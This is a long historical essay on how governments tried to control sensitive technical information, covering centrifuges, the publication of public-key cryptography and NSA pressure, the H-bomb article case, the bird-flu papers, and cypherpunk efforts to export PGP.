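A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to separate the isotope used in nuclear weapons. In 1960 American officials began to worry that countries could use centrifuges to make bomb material in secret. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, Secretary of State Christian Herter and John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, tried to persuade Western European allies to keep their centrifuge research secret and place it under export controls. The commission's staff recognised that secrecy could protect only the latest advances.

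Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that early centrifuges from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, each produced at most one unit of enrichment work a year, while its advanced models approached 100. But a weapons programme does not need the advanced models, because enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 units, which about 5,000 of the early machines could produce in a year.

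Controls on suppliers can still slow a country that relies on imports. ExportControls.info's *Preventing Illegal Exports* describes how Iraq ordered components for 50 centrifuges from European companies, using designs it had obtained with help from foreign experts. The Iraqis knew the parts might become obsolete but bought them early because they feared they couldn't get them later. Iraq had not built a working enrichment plant when the Gulf War began in 1991.

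The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan evaded such controls. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme. His network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya received parts and complete centrifuges, and ordered enough parts for about 10,000 more. The network had some of the parts for this order made in Malaysia, where export controls were weaker. In October 2003 Western authorities seized a shipment of them on its way to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, before it had enriched uranium on any significant scale.

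R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly any country could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and on once-secret American and British government studies. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Kemp says that the technology needed for a bomb has stayed the same while countries' industrial abilities have grown, and that access to the technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s.

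Iraq, Iran and Libya all went to foreign suppliers, which counts against Kemp's view. If a simple centrifuge was easy to build, they took a large risk of exposure to get something they could have made at home. They may have wanted better machines or quicker results, or lacked the engineers. Kemp's history is stronger evidence that countries can build centrifuges alone than that any particular country could do so quickly.

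If Kemp is right, supplier controls can delay a country by at most the extra time it needs to develop centrifuges at home instead of buying them. That delay may still be several years for a country with few engineers. Kemp also warns that a secret centrifuge programme is very hard to detect, so other governments may not know when the delay has ended. He concludes that governments should do more to change countries' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

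## How publication takes information out of control

For some technologies, a good description is most of what a buyer needs, although Pakistan still had to build the centrifuges after A. Q. Khan brought home the designs. A description can even be more useful than the object itself. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) describes a copper-based paint, developed by the US Navy, that let ships spend 18 months at sea with almost no loss of speed. In 1950 a Navy patent lawyer testified that he could give anyone a barrel of the paint and defy them to copy it in any reasonable time. But he thought a patent application for the paint should be secret, because an application "tells the complete story".

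Governments usually lose control of an idea in stages. Someone outside the government works it out independently, so no secrecy agreement binds them. They describe it in a paper or a talk, and readers take copies abroad. By then, refusing an export licence achieves little, because it stops only one more copy. There may also be no legal basis for requiring a licence, because most published information is exempt. Officials could do the most before the first paper appears, but they are least likely to know about the idea then.

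### A lock with two combinations

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages needed the same secret key, and a third party could intercept it when they shared it (Stay (1997), in *Cryptic Controversy*). In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles of public-key encryption, which works like a mailbox with two combinations. The owner gives everyone the combination for putting messages in and keeps the one for taking them out, so strangers can write to the owner in secret without meeting first. This was useful to businesses whose computers were starting to communicate. But it worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, because foreign governments could use it too.

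Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT soon found a practical method, known as RSA. The receiver picks two prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n together with another number, e. The sender writes the message as a number m, smaller than n, and calculates:

coded message = m^e mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The receiver raises the coded message to a private power, d, and takes the remainder again to recover m. This works if e × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). With p = 3, q = 11, e = 3 and d = 7, the message 4 becomes 31, and 31^7 divided by 33 leaves 4. Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11 and work out d, but no computer of the 1970s could do this for the product of two 100-digit primes. The method takes only a few lines to state, so a programmer who had the paper had almost everything needed to use it.

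A mathematician at GCHQ, NSA's British counterpart, had worked out essentially the same method in 1973. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but that did not stop outsiders from finding it. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Henry Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's magazine, the agency regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, although it accepted that they had used no classified material.

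### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to present more of his group's work at a symposium. Meyer warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking ITAR, the State Department's arms export rules. He gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for NSA. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative.

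Hellman had asked NSA staff which areas of research he should avoid, and they had refused to say. He now consulted Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who concluded that publishing would not in itself break the law. Schwartz thought a prosecutor might still call a public talk an export of arms, though the case might fail on free-speech grounds. As Hellman remembers it, Schwartz added that Stanford would defend him but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him. Schwartz also thought a professor could better withstand a long court case than students could, so on 10 October 1977 Hellman presented the papers of his students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig while they stood beside him on the stage. The government took no action.

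At MIT, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman offered their technical report on the RSA encryption method to anyone who sent a stamped, addressed envelope, and *Scientific American* described the method in August 1977. About 7,000 people asked for a copy. MIT held up the mailing while its lawyers considered the export rules, then sent the reports out, after which no licensing decision could have made the method secret again.

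The law was circular. According to a memorandum for the Commerce Department, quoted by the House Committee on Government Operations, ITAR no longer controlled unclassified information once someone had published it in the United States, but officials could treat the act of publishing it as a violation. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that ITAR was unconstitutional where it required private scientists to get official permission before publishing their ideas about cryptography, which is a prior restraint. They thought a narrower rule with proper safeguards might be constitutional. The opinion stayed unpublished for nearly two years, and NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, disagreed with it. In February 1980 the State Department announced that ITAR did not require review before publication in the United States, but researchers still needed approval to disclose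 some cryptographic methods to foreigners at a conference.

### Two secrecy orders

NSA could also use the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets a defence agency have the Patent Office withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. He risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he explained its principles to anyone but federal agents. After protests and press reports, the government lifted the order in June (Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*). Inman called the order a bureaucratic error, because the material had already appeared in print.

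Inman personally approved the other order, on a cheap voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle planned to sell. An NSA history, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), describes the dispute inside the agency. Neither the research directorate nor the directorate that protects American communications wanted the order. A senior official wrote that so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The operations directorate thought the device was dangerous, and Inman decided to err on the side of national security. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, an Army reviewer had also advised against secrecy. The inventors told their story to *Science* in September 1978, and the government lifted the order the next month.

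By 1980 NSA had only seven secrecy orders in force, and six of them covered inventions from the 1930s. William Friedman, the government's leading cryptologist, was the inventor of four of those six. Secrecy lasted for decades when the inventor worked for the government and had never published the work, but it failed even for Friedman's work once he had published it. In the late 1950s NSA reportedly classified a treatise of his that had circulated freely for more than thirty years, and in 1974 the Library of Congress put it on microfilm for readers.

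### Inman's case for restraint

In a speech in January 1979, Inman argued that if academics learned to break the kinds of codes that NSA was breaking, foreign governments would read their papers and improve their own codes. Academics might also publish principles on which secret American systems relied. The second risk was serious because codes stay in use for so long. Some American equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and by 1982 NSA was working on systems meant to last until 2030.

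He proposed restricting only a central core of critical information, not stopping academic research. The government would have to justify each restriction in court and compensate anyone who lost money. In 1980 he told a House subcommittee that he could not describe his evidence in an open hearing, but that an intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which the country had lost vital information through publication.

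Davida answered that theory and application often differed little in computer science, since a microprocessor could turn an abstract procedure into a working machine almost overnight. The historian David Kahn thought that policing ideas was impossible and would harm the country more than it helped. Inman accepted that it would be extraordinarily difficult and said no system could work without researchers' agreement. He had already sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, but the NSA history calls the bill "dead on arrival".

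NSA also tried to influence research before there was anything to publish. It reviewed grant proposals on cryptography for the National Science Foundation (NSF), including the one that paid for Rivest's work on RSA. According to NSA's own history, it approved that proposal because the wording was too general for anyone to spot the threat. In August 1980 NSF told Adleman that it would not fund the parts of his new proposal that NSA wanted to fund itself. Adleman refused NSA's money because he feared that the agency might classify his results. NSF made the award that December, on condition that it could hold back potentially classifiable results for up to 60 days. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's next grant and negotiated a change.

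### The voluntary review scheme

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group to find a compromise. It had nine members, including Davida and the NSA's general counsel. None of the members from outside the government had seen classified evidence, so they accepted as a working hypothesis that some publications could endanger national security.

The group rejected compulsory review and in 1981 recommended a voluntary trial. NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to a journal, and would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could ignore the result. Only Davida dissented, arguing that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one.

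By 1982 NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and it resolved both cases with the authors. These figures are consistent with dangerous papers being rare, but they exclude papers that authors never submitted. NSA worried most that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, as RSA had. Wallerstein doubted that the scheme would work as well in other sciences. Cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than a hundred papers a year, and a government agency with the expertise to judge their work.

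Accounts of what happened next conflict. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) says the scheme was still in effect, had led to only a few requests for changes, and had done no apparent lasting harm to research. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" after about a decade as uses for cryptography multiplied.

### Directive NSDD-189

By the early 1980s the same conflict had spread to other sciences, as officials tried to limit foreign researchers' access to conferences and laboratories. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that relying on secrecy for security would discourage research and eventually weaken the country's technology, and therefore its security. President Reagan largely adopted this view in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985.

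The directive covers fundamental research, which it defines much as the EAR now do. The results are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded research of this kind at a university, the government must classify it. An agency may not restrict publication of such research if it is unclassified, unless a statute allows this.

That exception left the export control statutes in place, and the directive gave much less protection to people who turned published ideas into products. A professor could publish an encryption method, but a company still needed a licence to export a program that used it. This difference mattered when a programmer wrote the encryption program PGP and gave it away.

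### The hydrogen-bomb article

The strictest secrecy law covered nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a classified document. In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" by Howard Morland. The government asked a federal court to block publication.

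In March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren blocked publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb, in what he believed was the first injunction of its kind in American history. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a country also needs large industries and skilled scientists to build the bomb. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys". As an example, he noted that French physicists in the late 1930s had neglected a basic feature of chain reactions, and that nobody saw the mistake for about a year. He also reasoned that a mistaken injunction could be corrected later, but a nuclear war resulting from publication could not be undone.

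In June, the defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was already out. They pointed out that two government reports had stood on open shelves at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for several years after officials declassified them by mistake. Both sides agreed that one report revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret. Warren's second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) held that the error had not legally put the reports in the public domain, although he could not tell whether foreign agents had read them. He dismissed recent newspaper and magazine articles as speculative or incomplete. The government classified this opinion, and the defendants were not allowed to read it.

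Other people then published the material. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it (First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*). Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the secret in a letter to another senator. In September the *Madison Press Connection* printed Hansen's letter in full, and a day later the Justice Department dropped the case, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November.

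The injunction delayed Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb by about eight months, and no appeals court ever ruled on whether the injunction was constitutional. The lawsuit may have made the secret of the bomb's design easier to find. Before it, a foreign scientist reading the open literature would have had to guess which of many ideas were right, but the government's objections helped to show which ones mattered. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the help of the article, though a country that had done so would have reason to hide it.

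### The bird-flu papers

In 2011 two laboratories modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier led the team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

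The board wanted public health researchers to receive the missing details privately, but nobody had a working system for deciding who should get them. Export law made this harder, because sending unpublished details to a foreign laboratory might need a licence, even though publishing them would not. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's in full. Both appeared within three months.

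The Dutch government also insisted that Fouchier needed an export licence to send his manuscript to *Science*, in the United States. He first said he would submit it without one, then applied under protest and received the licence within days. Erasmus challenged the requirement in court. European rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, but in September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled that neither exemption applied. It found that the work had a practical aim, so it was not basic research. In July 2015 an appeals court annulled that ruling on procedural grounds, without deciding whether Fouchier had needed a licence.

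The legal question was therefore still open three years after the paper became public. A licence to send a manuscript to a journal is in effect a licence to publish, because the journal will make it available to everyone. The official who grants it cannot attach the conditions on end use and re-export that make licences for machines useful.

### What a text leaves out

Publishing instructions does not guarantee that anyone can follow them. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known case for this in 1995, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down, such as a designer's sense of which simplifications in a calculation are safe. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers, who described years of apprenticeship and heavy reliance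 on judgement. They concluded that if a generation stopped designing and testing weapons, much of the ability could disappear even though the documents survived, and later designers would have to reinvent part of it.

They also looked at how long other countries took to build a bomb. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and Britain had scientists who had helped build it. Both countries still took longer than the original American project. These delays are ambiguous evidence that tacit skill matters, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which takes years however well the designers understand the bomb.

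In the Nth Country Experiment, which began in 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory tested whether physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience could design a nuclear bomb from unclassified sources. Three physicists took part, two at a time. They chose an implosion bomb, which squeezes plutonium with explosives, because the simpler gun design seemed too easy. By 1967 they had spent about three person-years and produced a design that the laboratory judged workable, with a yield comparable to that of the Hiroshima bomb.

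This is strong evidence that a first bomb design doesn't depend on contact with experienced designers, but it is weaker evidence about building a bomb, because the physicists never machined plutonium or cast explosives. When they wanted an experiment, they described it on paper and the laboratory's experts told them what the result would have been, so they avoided the hands-on work in which tacit skill matters most. They also designed a basic fission bomb, while MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviews were mostly about the more advanced weapons in the American arsenal.

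The Commerce Department had reached a similar view about technology in general, telling Congress in 1980 that publication without any contact between the people providing and acquiring information was "usually a relatively ineffective means of transferring technology". It advised against monitoring the country's technical publications, which included about 1.5 million reports in 1978 alone. Less than a month later, it got the organisers of a California conference on computer memory to withdraw their invitations to Soviet and East European scientists. Unlike publication, a conference lets visitors ask questions, which makes the two decisions easier to reconcile.

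Encryption takes some tacit skill, though much less than building a bomb. Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs that people who used strong systems often made mistakes, such as choosing bad keys, that let an intelligence agency read their messages. Inman recalled that foreign traffic became encrypted much more slowly than NSA had expected, because there was "no demand" for good systems outside governments. Publication ended the government's control over the idea in 1977, but most of the damage Inman feared came much later. By 2014 he was more worried about thefts from poorly protected American companies, and said he would have wanted strong encryption to reach them sooner.

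### When publication helps defenders

His change of mind raises the question of how much a publication helps people protect themselves, which export control law largely does not address. In their 2020 paper *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe compare how much publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

Some of their factors apply to both attackers and defenders. Publication makes little difference to people who already have the knowledge or would soon discover it. It also does little for people who cannot understand the text or who lack the means to act on it, including tacit skill. Other factors concern only defence: how many people will work on a solution once they know about the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how cheaply it can reach everyone who needs it.

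Publishing software flaws often does well on these tests. Once a researcher reveals a flaw, the manufacturer can write a fix and send it to millions of computers within days. Publication also pressures manufacturers that would rather do nothing. Many computer security researchers therefore favour disclosure, usually after giving the manufacturer time to prepare a fix.

The case for publishing the hydrogen-bomb article is weak, because no reader could use it to build a defence against the bomb. The bird-flu papers are harder to judge. Laboratories could look for the published mutations in wild viruses and get some warning of a pandemic, but developing a vaccine and giving it to billions of people takes far longer than fixing software. For encryption, the answer depends on who counts as the attacker, because RSA could protect a bank from thieves or a foreign ministry from the NSA.

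Shevlane and Dafoe wrote the paper because AI researchers were debating whether to publish work that others could misuse, and often took computer security as their model. They warn against assuming that computer security's disclosure practices will suit AI. Many harmful uses of AI exploit people or institutions instead of faulty code. For example, a researcher who publishes a better way to generate convincing fake text cannot also release a fix that makes readers harder to deceive.

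## How civil disobedience spread encryption software

By 1990 the mathematics of public-key encryption had been in print for more than a decade, but Americans still needed a licence to export software that used it. During the 1990s a number of programmers set out to get such software abroad despite the rule. Many of them belonged to the cypherpunks, a loose group that formed around San Francisco in 1992 and held most of its discussions on an email list. They wanted everyone to have strong encryption, and they generally had more faith in writing software than in lobbying Congress.

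People often call these efforts civil disobedience. In the best-known definition of the term, reprinted in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, the philosopher John Rawls describes it as a public, non-violent, conscientious and political act that is contrary to law and usually aims to change a law or policy. The person acts openly and accepts the legal consequences, which helps convince the majority that they are sincere and respect the law in general. Someone who breaks a law only to get a court ruling on it is raising a test case, because they would obey the law if they lost. Rawls calls it conscientious evasion when someone breaks a law secretly for reasons of conscience, as people did when they defied fugitive slave laws.

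Other philosophers find parts of this too strict, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*. The advance warning Rawls expects may let the authorities prevent the act. Some writers allow secrecy if the person claims responsibility afterwards, and some think it unreasonable to expect anyone to accept a very long sentence. The objection to long sentences matters for encryption because violating the arms export law could bring up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, according to Stay.

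### PGP and the "US only" label

Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Boulder, Colorado, had worked for the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, and police had once arrested him at a protest in Nevada. Johnson's *The Crypto Wars* says he had wanted to build privacy tools for peace activists since the 1980s. In January 1991 Senator Joseph Biden co-sponsored a bill that urged communications companies to ensure the government could read messages when the law authorised it. This provision was not binding, but Zimmermann feared that a ban on secure encryption would follow. He hurried to finish his encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), and missed five mortgage payments while he worked on it. In a sworn statement, *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, he later said he wanted the American public to have cryptography "before it became illegal to use it".

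PGP let people with ordinary home computers send each other secret email. Because RSA encryption is slow, PGP encrypted each message with a faster cipher and a new key. It then encrypted that key with the recipient's public RSA key and sent it with the message.

Zimmermann describes the release of PGP in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001). On 5 June 1991 he sent the program to a friend, Allan Hoeltje, who posted it to Peacenet, a network whose users included political activists around the world. He also sent it to Kelly Goen, who put it on many American bulletin boards and on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups. At Zimmermann's request, Goen marked the Usenet copy "US only". The label was only advice to readers, so computers abroad still received the program. Zimmermann says he knew so little about Usenet that he thought the label controlled where the post went.

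In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021), he added that he had wanted PGP to spread worldwide, especially to people who needed protection from their own governments, but could not say so while prosecutors were looking for proof of intent. The two accounts are compatible, since he may have hoped that foreigners would get the program while trying not to export it himself. But the later account makes the label weaker evidence that he wanted to keep PGP in the United States.

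Volunteers from several countries then offered to improve the program. The first release used a weak cipher that Zimmermann had designed himself. In September 1992 the team released PGP 2.0, which replaced his cipher with IDEA, a cipher from Switzerland, and worked in about ten foreign languages. The source code was also public. Robert Morris, a retired NSA scientist, told Zimmermann in 2004 that this had particularly worried the agency, because it expected the code to teach many people how to write strong encryption software.

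Zimmermann's actions only partly fit Rawls's definition. He acted conscientiously and put his name to the program, but he was trying to get ahead of a law that did not yet exist. Rawls's protester tries to change the majority's mind, whereas Zimmermann told the Internet Hall of Fame that he had "to change the facts on the ground" before Congress acted, so that a ban would come too late whatever the majority wanted. Rawls also thought that people should normally try legal means first, and those means worked here. Civil liberties groups protested, and the Senate dropped the resolution shortly after PGP came out.

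### Three years under investigation

In February 1993 two federal agents telephoned Zimmermann and asked to talk about PGP. The Customs Service was investigating whether he had exported a munition without a licence, and a federal grand jury in San Jose, California, took up the case that year. In November 1994 customs officers stopped him at Dulles airport, near Washington, as he returned from a speaking tour in Europe. They searched his luggage and questioned him without a lawyer, although he repeatedly asked for one.

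It was unclear whether he had broken the law. Goen had posted the program inside the United States, and no court had decided whether a domestic post that foreigners could copy counted as an export. Stay describes a second dispute, over the State Department's rules. Many software developers argued that PGP was technical data in the public domain and so needed no licence. But the Munitions List named encryption software itself, and that entry could be read as overriding the public-domain exemption.

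Zimmermann did not seek punishment to make a point. He maintained throughout that he had not put PGP on the internet himself, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). His lawyer, Philip Dubois, told the Irish Times that Zimmermann had never intentionally exported PGP and had given it to friends as "a political statement" (*Zimmermann case dropped*). Rawls would probably have wanted a franker admission, though Zimmermann had good reason not to make one because he faced ten years in prison.

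Other people took risks too. The prosecutors investigated a second person, whom Dubois refused to name even after the case ended. Zimmermann left Hal Finney, an American who had worked on PGP 2.0, out of his acknowledgements in 1994. He later explained, in a note to his *Author's preface to the book*, that it had not been safe to mention someone who lived within easy reach of American prosecutors.

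On 11 January 1996 the US Attorney's office announced, without giving a reason, that it would prosecute nobody over the posting. Dubois (1996), in *News Release*, suggested that Zimmermann might not have broken the law. He also suggested that the government might have feared a ruling that posting software on an American site was not an export, or that the whole export control was unconstitutional. Dubois warned that exporting encryption software was still illegal, and the prosecutor said that the law had not changed.

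The case worried Zimmermann a great deal and cost him some money, although his lawyers did most of their work for free. It did nothing to reverse the spread of PGP. Zimmermann thought the investigation had helped the program spread, because reporters wrote about it and some users liked its forbidden reputation.

### Printing the program as a book

Meanwhile, Zimmermann and his supporters had found a way to export the code that was much easier to defend in court. The State Department had already allowed the export of Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook that contained encryption source code, but not the export of a disk containing the same code. The engineer Philip Karn challenged this distinction in court. Zimmermann concluded that if he printed all of PGP's source code as a book that anyone could find in a library, the government would find it politically difficult to block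 its export.

On 24 January 1995 MIT Press sent the State Department proofs of *PGP: Source Code and Internals* and asked it to confirm that the book did not need an export licence. According to *Declaration of Robert V. Prior*, Prior, the press's editor, telephoned the department every week or two but got no decision. On 6 June the press shipped the book to its British warehouse, to shops across Europe and in Israel, Australia and Japan, and to individual buyers. The same day, an official told Prior that the Commerce Department had no objection but that the NSA was recommending export controls. The State Department never replied, and two printings of the book sold out.

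MIT Press met Rawls's requirement that civil disobedience be open, since it gave the government more than four months' notice. But it claimed to be obeying the law, so its action was not civil disobedience in his sense. Its involvement also moved the risk to a famous university from a single programmer who had a mortgage to pay.

The printed source code was useful only if readers could turn it back into a program. By September 1995 Michael Hortmann, a mathematician at the University of Bremen, had asked students to scan the whole book. In *new source of PGP sourcecode* (1995) he explains that character-recognition software was turning the page images into text. He expected the compiler, which translates source code into a working program, to catch any mistakes the editors missed. He planned to keep every intermediate file to prove that the code came from the book rather than an illegal download.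 He also held back the result until he knew whether German law allowed him to publish it.

In mid-June 1997, Zimmermann's company, Pretty Good Privacy, Inc., repeated the exercise on a larger scale. It published the source code of PGP 5.0 in 12 volumes totalling more than 6,000 pages, printed in OCR-B, a typeface that scanners read easily. By then the Commerce Department controlled exports of commercial encryption, and its regulations expressly exempted printed source code, as the company pointed out in the program's licence.

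Accounts differ on how the books reached Europe. Ståle Schumacher, the Norwegian who organised the scanning, said that Zimmermann and the company had no part in the project, and The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reports that he and other activists bought the books. But Gene Hoffman, then a manager at the company, says in *The History of Code is Free Speech* (2020) that he secretly packed a set and gave it at a cypherpunks meeting to a man known as Lucky Green, who sent it by FedEx. They may both be right, if Schumacher meant only the scanning or did not know who had packed the box. Hoffman's memory is not perfect, since he also places the transfer of encryption export controls to the Commerce Department after these events, though it happened the year before.

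According to Hoffman, a photograph of the FedEx slip soon appeared on a Swedish website, and a Commerce Department official called the company's lawyer, Bob Kohn. Kohn told the programmers to take backups home every night in case the FBI raided the office. Two weeks later the department told him it had closed the investigation because selling a book was legal.

The work abroad was tedious. Green (1997) appealed for volunteers outside the United States to proofread 100 pages each using an error-correcting program. More than 70 people spent over 1,000 hours on the job, according to Financial Cryptography's *Historical copy of PGP 5.0i for sale* (2008), which comes to about ten minutes a page. They finished in August at a hackers' festival in the Netherlands, where up to about 20 volunteers at a time worked through the last damaged pages over two days and uploaded the result at around three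 on a Sunday morning.

The export control had therefore delayed a lawful European copy by about two months, and an unlawful one by much less. While the scanning was still going on, The Irish Times reported that somebody had already put the American electronic version on a Dutch server. Schumacher's volunteers gave foreigners a lawful copy of technology that they could mostly already download. This mattered to companies and universities that could not risk using smuggled software.

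The lawful route also became easier. By January 1998, Schumacher and a colleague, Teun Nijssen, had scanned and proofread the next version, PGP 5.5, by themselves (Camphausen, 1998, *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading*).

### Signatures, shirts and one piece in 713

Other protesters cared less about moving software than about making the rules look ridiculous. On 9 March 1995 Adam Back, a computer scientist at the University of Exeter in England, posted a program to the cypherpunks' list that performed RSA encryption in five lines of the language Perl. *Original version* (1995) reprints it with Finney's explanation of how it worked. Back and others soon shortened it to three lines. The program could be so short because dc, a calculator program already on many computers, did the arithmetic with very long numbers.

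Back asked people to put the three lines in their email signatures. In *Please use this sig* he warned Americans that the government had told Peter Junger, a law professor who sued over the rules, that exporting this program in electronic form was illegal. He also wrote that hundreds of Americans had already done so, and thought the authorities were very unlikely to pursue them all. Back ran little risk under American law because he was British and worked in Britain.

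An American who knowingly sent those lines to a foreign reader came closer to Rawls's definition of civil disobedience than Zimmermann had. The act was open, signed, harmless and, as the government read the law, illegal. But the senders relied on safety in numbers, so few showed that they would have accepted a penalty. They also sent almost no new capability abroad, because RSA had been in print since 1977 and the program could not create keys or manage email.

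The code also appeared on T-shirts. Cook (2026), in *RSA munitions T-shirt*, writes that the shirt counted as a munition, but an earlier account by Stewart (1997), a member of the cypherpunks' list, suggests that the government never decided. In that account, Raph Levien applied for permission to export the shirt, and officials neither granted nor refused it, despite promising to answer within days. Applying was legal. Officials would have looked foolish if they had called a shirt a weapon, and approval would have undermined their case for restricting the same code in email. Someone also had the code tattooed, and Back circulated pictures of the tattoo under the title *BIO-MUNITION* (1995).

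Dave Merriman printed the program on a shirt as a barcode and found, after some fiddling, that a hand-held reader could scan it. He also took part in a scheme to export PGP in pieces. A web page at Exeter divided PGP into 713 parts and invited each visitor to put the next one in their email signature. Merriman's was number 15. No part was useful alone, but anyone with all 713 could rebuild PGP. The scheme was a clumsy way to distribute a program that foreigners could already download whole, but it raised the question of who, if anyone, would be the exporter when hundreds of people each sent a fragment.

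Vincent Cate, who ran an internet business on the Caribbean island of Anguilla, made the offence even easier to commit. His "International Arms Trafficker Training Page" had a button that sent the three-line program from the visitor's computer to a server in Anguilla. Under the government's reading of the law, an American who clicked it was deliberately exporting the program, and Cate offered to list the names of those who did. The extra copies had no practical use, and the page was meant to create more offenders than any prosecutor would want to charge.

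A federal appeals court ruled for the mathematician Daniel Bernstein in his challenge to the rules. In May 1999, after the ruling, activists called for a thousand American sites to offer strong encryption without restrictions (Packet Storm, in *crypto-free.htm is a paper on cryptography freedom*). Participants could say they were relying on a court's reading of the Constitution, so this too was closer to a test case than to Rawls's civil disobedience.

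### The RC4 leak

RC4 was a fast cipher that Ron Rivest had designed for RSA Data Security, which licensed it to software makers and kept its workings secret. In September 1994, someone sent source code for it to the cypherpunks' mailing list through an anonymous remailer, a service that removes the sender's name from an email. People who owned licensed software tested the code and found that it gave the same results as the licensed version.

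The leak let programmers anywhere write compatible software without paying the company or asking the American government for permission. It also let them use keys much longer than 40 bits, the longest the government readily approved for exported products with RC4. A well-equipped opponent could try every possible 40-bit key.

The sender may have broken a confidentiality agreement, and perhaps export law as well if the message came from the United States. Nobody publicly claimed responsibility, so the sender ran little risk of punishment, while RSA Data Security lost its trade secret. The sender's motive is unknown, and the act may have been conscientious evasion, a prank or the result of a grudge. It was not civil disobedience even on the looser definitions, because no identifiable person was ready to defend it.

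### Who used the software, and for what

Nobody kept a reliable count of PGP's users. Zimmermann wrote in 2001 that it was almost the only way anyone encrypted email, which shows that it had few rivals but doesn't show how many people encrypted their email. Most of the stories about its use also come from Zimmermann, who had good reason to repeat the flattering ones.

Some of Zimmermann's claims about PGP's use are fairly specific. In his sworn statement of 1996, he named Amnesty International and the human rights group of the American Association for the Advancement of Science as users, and said that PGP protected witnesses to abuses in the Balkans, Burma, Guatemala and Tibet. He attached emails from such organisations, with the names removed for their safety. In October 1993, as Boris Yeltsin's forces shelled the Russian parliament, a man in Latvia wrote to Zimmermann that PGP was already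 widespread "from Baltic to Far East". Zimmermann made his largest claim, that PGP helped 8,000 civilians escape danger in Kosovo, in his 2021 anniversary note, but gave no details that would let anyone check it.

Some independent evidence suggests that the encryption worked. Johnson reports that the NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden included intercepted messages with a note that no decryption was available because the sender had used PGP. The note does not show whether the senders were dissidents, spies or drug dealers.

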